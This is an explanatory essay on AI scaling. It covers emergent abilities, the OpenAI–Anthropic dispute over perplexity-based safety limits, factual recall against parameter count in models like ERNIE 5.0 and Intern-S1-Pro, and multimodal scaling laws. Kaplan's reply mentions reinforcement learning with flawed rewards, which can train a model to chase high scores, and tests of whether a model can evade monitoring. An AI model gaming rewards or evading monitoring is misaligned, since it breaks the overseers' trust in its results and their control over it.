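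Synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written, could stretch the supply of training text further. Moonshot tested this with Kimi K2 by training on the same factual text in different forms and then asking short factual questions. The model answered 24% correctly after ten passes over the original and 29% after a single pass over ten reworded versions. Rewording adds no new facts, so the gain must come from making the existing ones easier to learn. But when Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, rare material disappeared first and quality then collapsed. In later experiments, keeping the original human text in the training data prevented this, and developers normally do keep it.

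Better data selection may matter as much as quantity. SK Telecom had collected about 16.2 trillion tokens, roughly twice what it had the compute to use, so it kept the text that its classifiers rated most educational and saved the most difficult material for later in training. The new model was trained on 8.5 trillion tokens, compared with about 10 trillion for its predecessor, but did better across the board, by more than 30 percentage points on some tests. The company also changed the architecture and added much more material on programming and tool use, so data selection can't explain all of the improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to treat D as a simple count, because the formula's constants apply to a particular body of text and change when the text is better.

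The worry about running out of similar web text is therefore reasonable, but it is a weaker reason to expect loss to stop falling, because developers can also improve the data, add images and sound, or find methods that learn more from each token. By OpenAI's measurements, loss fell faster in 2026 than in any of the previous years.

### Whether lower loss brings new abilities

Chinchilla is some evidence that lower loss makes a model more capable, since it scored higher than Gopher in subjects as different as law, biology and history. But the gains were modest, and many researchers were more struck by abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Its examples include arithmetic, logical argument and understanding figures of speech. Typically, scores stay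 near zero or at the level of guessing through several increases in model size, then climb steeply.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that the jump often comes from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right 50% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability 0.50¹⁰, or about 0.001, so it would probably score zero on a test with 200 questions. At 80% per token the probability is about 0.11, at 90% it is 0.35, and at 99% it is 0.90. A steady improvement in per-token accuracy therefore looks like a long stretch near zero followed by a sudden jump.

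To test the idea, they rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT models by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct. The jumps mostly disappeared. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this a double dissociation because the choice of measure could both remove and create emergence. They add that these results do not refute every report of emergence.

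The objection is convincing about the shape of the curve, but it has less bearing on whether the change matters, because someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from one with nine digits out of ten right. The effect is stronger in long tasks. At 99% reliability per step, a model would almost never complete 1,000 steps without error, while at 99.99% it would succeed about nine times in ten. Real models can notice and repair mistakes, so their success rates would be higher than this, but a small fall in loss could plausibly turn a model that never finishes a long proof into one that often does.

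Newer work suggests that scoring rules do not fully explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, including Wu Dao's Jie Tang, trained models of different sizes on the same data. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size, which supports tracking loss rather than parameter count. On some tests, though, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when the researchers gave partial credit. Because the models shared the same data and design, the result does not show that models from different laboratories with equal loss would have equal ability.

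Predicting abilities in advance would best answer the complaint that the strong scaling hypothesis is unfalsifiable, and researchers have made some progress. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a successful forecast of the model's score on a set of programming problems, based on models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models directly on a task and used the results to estimate when larger ones would manage it without such training. In their best case, this worked for models with up to four times the compute. These methods require someone to name the task first. OpenAI could not have used them to learn that its models would begin solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that such abilities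 would appear at those levels of loss.

### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki's essay of November 2026 nevertheless proposes perplexity as a common measure of general intelligence. The argument starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. A token that a model gives a 50% probability takes one bit to store, and a token it gives 25% takes two. According to Pachocki, pretraining builds a good compressor, and later stages mostly draw out its latent abilities. If so, loss should remain informative after today's benchmarks become too easy. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and to cross each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the essay set no first limit and no date.

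OpenAI released data on 13 models with the proposal. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the research.

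The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the graph's shape might be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but reports that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of held-out data. Another concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A new tokenizer can change the average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, if a line of code has a total loss of 20, the average is 0.8 when the line has 25 tokens and 1.0 when it has 20.

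Measuring loss per character instead of per token would solve that problem, but the result would still depend on the text chosen. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character of English. It scored 0.34 on program code, 0.67 on web pages and 1.11 on mathematics exercises. A company that evaluates its models on code will therefore get a very different number from one that uses web pages. Microsoft's AI chief said that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low loss does not prove a model is accurate.

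Pachocki concedes that comparison is difficult and that nobody knows E, the floor on loss for OpenAI's code. Near that floor, loss would fall more slowly even if ability kept improving at the same rate, so equal reductions in loss would no longer correspond to even roughly equal gains in ability.

Kaplan, whose 2020 paper began this line of research, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important here is that reinforcement learning can greatly increase ability without changing the pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's models differ even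 more in score at nearly equal losses, and a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3.

Kaplan also objects that such a limit would give developers a reason to make the number look better without making the model less capable. For instance, a company could leave code out of pretraining to keep the loss on code high, then teach the model to program afterwards. Developers might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a flawed reward can train a model to get high scores instead of doing what people want.

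Loss is still relevant despite these figures. Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 has both a much lower loss and a markedly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Pachocki lists the failure to count advances outside pretraining as one of the proposal's weaknesses. The two chief scientists disagree less about the evidence than about how much to rely on a single number. Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of fully trained models and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

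Both companies' figures also make it harder to measure progress by compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said many recent gains came from better algorithms and not simply from more compute.

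## Which abilities grow with parameter count

Prediction error is an average over very different kinds of token. A model can reliably predict the year in "the bridge opened in 1911" only if it has stored that fact, but it can predict the answer in "17 × 23 = 391" with a procedure that works for any two numbers. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that extra parameters matter much more for storing facts than for learning procedures. The founding year of an institution could plausibly be any of about 500 years, so storing it takes about nine bits, and better training cannot reduce that by much. A procedure takes limited space however many problems it solves, and better training can fit it into a smaller network. If Li is right, factual recall should keep growing with parameter count, while reasoning should depend more on training methods.

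### How many facts fit in a parameter

Nobody can count the facts in the web text that real models learn from, so Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) used biographies of invented people in *Physics of Language Models*. A program gave each person a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, then wrote short biographies from varied sentence templates. Because these were random, the researchers knew exactly how much information the details contained. There were 200 possible birth cities, so specifying one takes about 7.6 bits (log₂ 200). A birth date takes 16 bits, and all the details together take 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

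They then trained networks from scratch on only these biographies and measured the loss on the tokens that carry the facts. A network that has learned nothing about someone's birth city gives the right one a probability of 1/200, which corresponds to 7.6 bits of uncertainty. If training raises that probability to 50%, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the network has stored 6.6 bits. Adding up the stored bits and dividing by the number of parameters gives the capacity per parameter. They also proved that no network can reach a given loss on random facts without storing roughly that much information, so guessing cannot inflate the result.

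The main tests trained networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. The networks could also learn to answer questions about the people, as long as the biographies varied in wording. The same researchers had earlier found that a network trained on a single fixed biography per person could recite the text but answer almost no questions about it.

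Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts. It used 8.8% of its parameters on each token, yet stored only about 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than a dense network. Parameters that are idle most of the time can therefore still hold facts.

At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters would hold 2 × 10¹² bits, or 250 gigabytes. That is enough for the details of 42 billion invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters. If the model were a mixture of experts, its capacity would fall to about 190 gigabytes. Bojie Li cites a later estimate by Morris and colleagues (2025) of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the 250 gigabytes to 450.

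These totals are closer to upper limits than to estimates of what real models contain. The largest network in the main tests was 2,000 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. A biography is roughly 70 tokens long, so showing a model 42 billion of them 1,000 times each would take about 3,000 trillion tokens, over 100 times what Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Most web text also contains few useful facts. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Starting each useful passage with a marker, similar to a reliable website's name, reduced that drop to a factor of two.

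### Factual recall in real models

Bojie Li tested recall with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from facts that almost every model gets right to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. The final analysis dropped 89 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer, and covered 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation. Among the mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation and active parameters for only 41%. This fits the laboratory result that inactive experts store facts.

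Part of the relationship comes from how Li chose the questions, which favours large models. Li sorted them by difficulty using six models of increasing capability, and discarded the 15% or so that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was not filtered this way, but size also accounts for 90% of the variation in its scores, though only ten models had usable results. The direction of the relationship is therefore more certain than its strength.

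Newer models were no better at recall than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by 0.13 points a month after Li adjusted for size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reanalysed an earlier version of the study in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, and this result held in every check, including those that allowed for differences between developers and model families.

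Li's size estimates for closed models did not hold up. Sturb and LawrenceC found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code raised negative scores to zero although the paper said otherwise. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. Li later changed the scoring, and the revised paper puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. It also puts MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion, at 1.4 trillion. Recall may therefore indicate only the rough scale of a closed model.

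How often a model declines to answer also affects its score, because the test gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. But on one of the harder levels, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the drop does not show that the newer model had stored fewer facts.

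Recall also depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. For institutions and places with entries in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Li suggests this is because text about a famous bridge nearly always includes its name but seldom its opening year. Larger networks also seem to learn a fact from fewer repetitions, according to Chang and colleagues (2024), cited by Li. Their better recall therefore does not prove that smaller networks lack the capacity to store more facts.

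### Strong recall and weaker mathematics in ERNIE 5.0

A trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Baidu shows how far recall and reasoning can diverge. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (ERNIE Team, 2026) compares it with four other models on many tests, including SimpleQA and HMMT, a mathematics contest that students at Harvard and MIT organise.

| Model | SimpleQA | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
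| ERNIE 5.0 | 74.0 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.3 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.0 | 86.7 |

The models rank in quite different orders on the two tests, which they would not do if the scores mainly reflected a single general ability that grows with size. ERNIE 5.0 was best at recall and worst at mathematics. DeepSeek V3.2, which has about 670 billion total parameters, scored far below ERNIE 5.0 on recall but seven points above it in mathematics. The other three models are closed, so the table cannot show how either score changes with size. Training priorities probably explain some of the pattern, since Baidu describes ERNIE 5.0 as aiming for balanced ability rather than top results in competition-style reasoning.

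Baidu's results for pretrained models, before reinforcement learning, allow a closer comparison, between Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2. K2 has a trillion total parameters, more than DeepSeek, but slightly fewer active ones (32 billion against 37 billion). K2 scored three to nine points higher on all four factual tests. DeepSeek did better on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two were almost level on a mathematics test, and K2 was better at programming. This is what we would expect if total parameters mattered for recall and other factors mattered more for reasoning, but the companies also used different training data.

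### Removing most of ERNIE 5.0's parameters

Baidu trained ERNIE 5.0 to work with parts missing so that engineers could later cut it down. Pretraining applied three reductions separately, skipping some layers in a quarter of cases, restricting the router to a random subset of the experts in a fifth, and using fewer experts per token in a fifth.

The team took an experimental version of the model and reduced it in all three ways, leaving 35.8% of the total parameters and 53.7% of the active ones. The reduced model went through the same later stages of training as the full one. It averaged 75.17 on seven tests, compared with 75.55 for the full model. It scored about two points lower on both programming and simulated customer-service tasks, but slightly higher on three tests of reasoning about images. In a separate trial, the team kept every parameter but used only a quarter as many experts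 per token. That version averaged 74.43 and generated text over 15% faster.

The result suggests that a model can lose most of its parameters after pretraining and still do nearly as well on these seven tests. It does not show that Baidu could have trained the smaller model from scratch to the same standard. The remaining parameters were trained alongside the ones Baidu removed, in a pretraining run sized for the full network, so the smaller model benefited from that run. The extra parameters may have helped the network learn even if it could later do without them. To find out, Baidu would have to train a network of the smaller size from scratch on the same data, and the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* does not include that comparison.

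Trials on a much smaller network, with 3.2 billion total parameters, are a further reason for caution. Removing half the experts raised the loss from 1.96 to 2.22, and removing a quarter of the layers raised it from 1.94 to 2.14. Using four experts per token instead of eight made almost no difference. The team measured these losses without further training after the cuts, whereas the large reduced model could have recovered during later training stages. Baidu does not report how the cuts affected the large model's loss.

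The seven tests also include no text-only test of factual recall, such as SimpleQA, though recall should decline the most. By Li's measurements, cutting a model to 35.8% of its total parameters should lower recall by about seven points. One of Baidu's tests, SimpleVQA, consists of factual questions about pictures, and the score on it fell by only half a point. That is some evidence against a large loss, but SimpleVQA also depends on recognising what is in the picture. Running SimpleQA on both versions would be an easy and much more direct check.

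### Quadrupling the experts in Intern-S1-Pro

The Shanghai AI Laboratory enlarged a finished model by adding experts. *Intern-S1* (Intern-S1 Team, 2025) describes a scientific model with 241 billion total parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. *Intern-S1-Pro* (Intern-S1-Pro Team, 2026) expands that model to a trillion parameters by quadrupling the number of experts. The number of active parameters did not rise; it was 28 billion in the old model, including a 6-billion-parameter image encoder, and is 22 billion in the new one.

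The new experts started as copies of the old ones. The team divided them into eight groups and had the router choose one from each group, so every token still uses eight experts. Copying adds parameters but no knowledge or skill, so any improvement has to come from later training, as the copies diverge. In a trial on a 30-billion-parameter model, placing copies of the most-used experts in every group led to slightly better results than the original after 2,000 training steps. Spreading different experts across the groups led to a drop of more than 20 points.

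The full model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 83.5 to 86.6, or about a fifth fewer errors. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics contest, its score rose from 86.0 to 93.1, or about two more correct answers. But the team also trained it on 6 trillion more tokens of text and images, including 270 billion tokens of new captions for scientific figures, and changed the image encoder and the reinforcement learning. A fair test of size would give the original model the same new data and methods, and the team does not report one. Even if the extra experts produced the whole gain, quadrupling them would have added only three points on MMLU-Pro, although large gains are hard when scores are already this high.

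The gap was much larger on SciReasoner, a collection of 149 scientific tasks, where Intern-S1-Pro scored 55.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 14.7. Size cannot explain this gap, because Kimi K2.5 also has a trillion total parameters, and more active parameters than Intern-S1-Pro, but scored only 15.3. Intern-S1-Pro's training on more than 100 kinds of specialised scientific task is a more likely explanation. Some of its developers also helped create SciReasoner, and the team ran this test without extended reasoning, which may have put models that rely on it at a disadvantage. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Intern-S1-Pro on three of the team's nine scientific tests, including one about microscope images.

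The team also compared Intern-S1-Pro with Biology-Instruction, a specialist model trained on the same underlying biological data. Across 21 tasks, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 and the specialist 39.2. The team concludes that a large general model can make better use of specialised data than a specialist can. If so, learning from other fields helped with biology, which would be important evidence for general capability.

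The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the averages suggest. Two tasks account for nearly half the gap. Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.1 to the specialist's 2.6 on predicting how brightly a protein fluoresces, and 72.7 to 19.8 on predicting an enzyme's function. On the other 19 tasks, Intern-S1-Pro led by about eight points on average, and the specialist won four, including a 29-point lead on classifying families of RNA. Intern-S1-Pro's data also had the same biological content in more fluent wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results on varied wording suggest that such a change can matter a great deal. The team does not state the specialist's size or test the specialist on the reworded data. The comparison shows that a generalist can beat a specialist on most tasks in a narrow field, but it cannot separate the effects of size, general training and better-written data.

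### Small models that overtake larger ones

If better training can fit procedures into fewer parameters, small new models should overtake large old ones at reasoning but not at recall. Li tested this with scores that developers had published for open-weight models. At a fixed model size, scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.03 on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. Some of the GPQA Diamond gain may come from developers training their models for well-known tests, since they chose which scores to publish.

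Xiao and colleagues (2024) estimated that the number of parameters needed to match a given benchmark score halves about every 3.3 months. They fitted this rate to 29 open models and did not design it to cover obscure facts. If it applied to them, scores on Li's recall test should have risen by about 1.3 points a month for models of a fixed size, ten times the rate Li found.

Alibaba reported in 2025 that its pretrained Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters performed about as well as the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter model, and that the new models beat larger old ones in science, programming and reasoning. Qwen3 had trained on about twice as many tokens as the previous generation. In Baidu's 2026 results, DeepSeek V3.2 had much lower recall than the larger ERNIE 5.0 but beat it in mathematics and on one of three programming tests, while losing on the other two.

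These cases weaken the version of the scaling hypothesis that considers only parameter count. Adding parameters reliably lets a model recall more facts, but by Chollet's standard that is poor evidence of general intelligence, because recall depends on what was in the training data. In reasoning, developers have repeatedly matched larger models with smaller ones by improving the data and methods. Size still appears to help, since it accounts for about half of the variation in GPQA scores among the models Li compared. Some of the ability of small models may also come from large ones. Alibaba trained several of its smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of larger ones, so, like Baidu's reduced model, they benefited from pretraining at a larger scale.

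The gap in recall may matter less to users if the model can look things up. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that language models were unreliable on less popular facts when answering from memory, but did better when they could retrieve relevant text. A search tool can therefore replace some of the parameters a model would need to store obscure facts, although the model still has to recognise when to search.

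## What training on text and images together adds

Developers can also scale a model by training it on more kinds of data. Pictures and video could supplement the limited stock of human text, and they might make a model more general. If learning from pictures made a model better at text and reasoning, and didn't just add the useful skill of answering questions about pictures, that would be evidence of transfer between very different kinds of task.

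### How an image becomes tokens

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, combine images and text in about the simplest way possible. They resize each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into squares 14 pixels wide, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. With three colour values per pixel, each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. A single layer of multiplication converts these into a list as long as the one that represents a text token, and patches and words then go through the same layers. When the model processes a word, it can use only earlier tokens, but for a patch it can use every patch in the picture, since pictures have no reading order. The model reads images but writes only text, so training measures its errors on words. For instance, given a photograph and the words "a cat asleep on a", it has to predict "sofa".

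Most large models add an encoder, a separate network already trained on pictures paired with text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on the multimodal successor to Kimi K2, describes such an encoder and a small network that converts its output into the language model's format. ERNIE 5.0 combines two encoders, one for fine detail and one for meaning. It also merges each group of four neighbouring image patches into one token.

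Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples the number of patches, from 256 to 1,024 in the example above, and more patches require more computation. Developers therefore shrink pictures or merge patches, which may remove small details before they reach the language model.

A model that also draws pictures has to predict image tokens, and one way to do this is to have it choose from a fixed list, like a vocabulary. ERNIE 5.0 first predicts a coarse version of the picture and then finer ones, predicting all the tokens of each version at once. A separate network adds the last details. Baidu began training with a small image vocabulary and moved to larger ones later, because this made the early stages more stable. The model handles sound in a similar way, at 12.5 tokens a second.

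### Early and late fusion

The terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" cover two independent choices, whether to use a separate image encoder and when to introduce images in training. In late fusion, developers usually train a language model on text alone, join it to a separately trained image encoder, and continue training on captioned images. In the purest form of early fusion, a single network with no separate encoder starts from random parameters and trains on both text and images from the first step.

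Many models fall in between. ERNIE 5.0 was trained on text, images, video and sound from the start but uses encoders for pictures. Moonshot calls Kimi K2.5 natively multimodal because images made up a constant share of its joint training. But that training began from a nearly finished version of Kimi K2, which had already been trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, and added roughly as many tokens of mixed text and images. Images were therefore introduced about halfway through the model's total training.

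### Scaling laws for mixed data

Aghajanyan and colleagues published the first widely used scaling law for mixed data in 2023, after more than 250 training runs with seven kinds of data. For an equal mixture of two kinds, it has this form:

L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of models that train on only one of the two kinds of data. If the two kinds had no effect on each other, the mixed model's loss would be the average of L₁ and L₂. C is the most that training on both kinds can lower the loss. The last two terms measure how much the kinds compete for parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and both terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Suppose C is 0.10. If the competition terms add up to 0.15, the mixed model's loss is 0.05 above the average. If greater scale cuts them to 0.05, its loss is 0.05 below the average. Under this law, two kinds of data can therefore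 interfere with each other in a small model but help each other in a large one.

To test this, the team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on speech and text, and it clearly outperformed models trained on either alone. This supports the idea of a crossover, but the result may not hold for images, because speech is much closer to text than photographs are.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, extended this work with 268 runs on text, images and sound, using mixtures of experts with up to 8.3 billion total parameters. Their law starts from the Chinchilla formula. If images make up a share s of the training tokens and no data repeat, the loss on text is:

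L = E + A/(N·eᶜˢ)ᵅ + B/(D·eᵛˢ)ᵝ

Here D counts only the text tokens. The number c describes how images affect the parameters available for text, and v describes how they affect what the model learns from each text token. Negative values mean that images interfere with text. If c were −1 and a fifth of the tokens were images, eᶜˢ would be 0.82, and a model with a trillion parameters would predict text as if it had 820 billion.

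Khandelwal and colleagues found that text and images interfere with each other. Images disrupt sound even more, while sound barely affects text or images. They tested their law for predicting loss on three further runs, the largest with 12.6 billion parameters, and eight of nine predictions were within 2.6% of the measured losses. The ninth was further off, in a run that continued training a text-only model on data that was only one-fifth text. The model's text loss jumped and did not settle.

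In this formula, interference fades as the model and its data grow, but images cannot reduce E, the floor on text loss. The 2023 law allows images to lower that floor through its constant C. The two laws therefore give different predictions for very large models, and runs at the scale Khandelwal and colleagues used can't show which is right.

They also found little benefit from training on the same images or sound for more than two passes, compared with about four for text. Images can therefore extend the supply of training data, but mainly if developers keep finding new ones. Studies disagree about how many they need. Khandelwal and colleagues recommend increasing parameters and image tokens at about the same rate, whereas *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) finds that learning from images takes far more data than learning from text. The two studies convert images into tokens differently,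 which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Early and late fusion compared

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, to find out whether a separate encoder helps. They compared late-fusion models, which have one, with early-fusion models, which don't, and trained both from random parameters. With the same compute, the two types reached about the same loss, and ten times the compute cut the loss of each by about 11%. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, trained faster and used less memory. For a given amount of compute, the best late-fusion model also had more parameters than the best early-fusion model.

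The scaling exponents were close to those for text, and the fitted law predicted the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters to within about 0.6%. Mixed data therefore fit the weak scaling hypothesis about as well as text does. But the team mainly measured loss, and only 10% of the standard training mixture was plain text, so these runs provide little evidence about whether images improve a language model.

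The team also compared models trained from scratch with models that started from a text model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up on captions in fewer than 100 billion tokens, but they might need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text and pictures.

Moonshot varied when images appeared in training while holding the total amounts of text and image data fixed. Images made up a tenth of all training tokens in each of the three schedules below.

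| When images first appear | Share of images after that | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

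Introducing images at the start gave the best score in every column except text reasoning, where it was 0.1 points behind. Its advantage over the schedule that introduced them latest was nearly five points in visual reasoning. In text reasoning and programming, the advantage was less than one point, which could be chance.

In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) varied only when captioned pictures were introduced during training, and found a trade-off between performance on captions and on text. Every model had an encoder and trained on about 56 billion tokens of text and captioned pictures. In a model with a billion parameters, saving all the captions for the end lowered the loss on captions from 0.97 to 0.87 but raised the loss on text from 3.03 to 5.85, because the final stage had no text. Developers avoid this by keeping some text in the final stage.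 When that stage was 22% text, the text loss was 3.16 and accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, was 45.7%, compared with 48.6% when the data was mixed from the start.

Late fusion's lower caption loss did not lead to consistently better scores on visual tests. Its advantage on captions also shrank with model size, from 0.159 at 300 million parameters to 0.095 at a billion. If that trend continues, introducing images early is the better choice for large models.

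### One pool of experts in ERNIE 5.0

A patch of sky and a line of program code have little in common, so a network that handles both may benefit from processing them with partly separate parameters, as a mixture of experts allows. Shukor and colleagues gave early-fusion models eight experts per layer and sent each token to one of them. These models had a clearly lower loss than dense models with the same number of active parameters, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. When compute increased tenfold, the optimal number of training tokens for the mixture-of-experts models rose about 4.5-fold, while the optimal number of active parameters rose only 2.3-fold.

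They also tried reserving some experts for images and the rest for text, but this did worse than a learned router, even though the learned router also sent mostly text to some experts and mostly images to others. Specialisation was strongest in the first and last layers, while experts in the middle handled more of both. This seems reasonable, since the middle layers are the most likely to represent concepts, such as "dog", that can come from a word or a picture.

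ERNIE 5.0 applies the same principle in a model with over a trillion parameters, of which each token uses less than 3%. Text, images, video and sound share the same experts, and the router receives no label for a token's data type.

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes which experts the router selected after training. It used some heavily for every kind of data and others mainly for one kind, although nothing in the design required this specialization. Text tokens were spread fairly evenly across the experts in nearly every layer, while image, video and audio tokens were concentrated on fewer experts.

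Baidu also measured how far different kinds of data rely on the same experts. For each kind, the team listed the busiest 25% of experts in a layer. It then compared the lists in pairs, dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. If a layer had 100 experts and the text and image lists shared ten, the overlap would be 10/40, or 25%. Lists drawn at random would overlap by about 14%. Text overlapped most with sound, and its overlap with images and video grew in deeper layers. Baidu interprets this as a gradual shift from features specific to one kind of data towards shared meaning.

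That interpretation fits the results from the smaller models, except that their last layers became more specialised again. But the overlap shows only that the same parameters are active for both kinds of data. An expert could process words and pictures in unrelated ways, and even a shared representation wouldn't show that pictures had made the model better at text. Even two image tasks, understanding pictures and drawing them, had relatively little overlap in the experts they used.

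### Whether images improve text and reasoning

To measure what joint training adds, researchers need to compare a model trained on text and images with one trained on the same text alone. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Meta with networks of about 2 billion parameters and found that most of the benefit goes to one modality.

They first held the image data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores rose on every group of visual tests, especially tests of knowledge and of reading charts and documents. Then they held text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of pictures with captions. Scores on text tests fell slightly, which the team blames largely on the captions because they are written differently from ordinary text. Training the model to draw pictures had no clear effect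 on text or on most visual tests.

The effect on text also depended on what the pictures showed. In another experiment, half the training tokens were text and half were images that the model learned to generate. Natural photographs raised perplexity on text by 0.075, and video raised it by 0.052. Plain coloured backgrounds lowered it by 0.211, and random visual noise lowered it by 0.183. Plain backgrounds contain almost no information about the world, so the model can't have improved by learning about the world from them. Images must be able to affect training in some other way, so a small gain on text after adding them is weak evidence that a model has acquired general knowledge from them.

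The caption experiments by Liew and colleagues also suggest that training with captions slightly raises text loss overall. In their fitted formula, a caption token reduces text loss about 0.44 times as much as a text token does, but including captions also shifts the model away from ordinary text. For the 300-million-parameter model, the formula gives a text loss of about 3.38 without captions, while the team measured 3.41 with early fusion. The shift barely changed between models of 189 million and 3.5 billion parameters, so there was no sign that the interference becomes a benefit as models grow within this range.

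*Beyond Language Modeling* is more favourable, concluding that text and images complement each other and improve performance on later tasks. This need not contradict the other studies, because if training on text helps a model with images, that is enough to make a combined model better overall.

Transfer could be limited even between tasks that both involve images. Han and colleagues tested this with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They removed one concept, such as yellow, from the data for drawing but kept it in the data for answering questions, or did the reverse. A model that had learned a colour or shape in one task could not use it in the other. Spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects transferred to some extent from answering questions to drawing. In the other direction, hardly anything but counting transferred. But when further training included the missing colour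 or shape, models that had already learned to draw it learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had never been trained on it.

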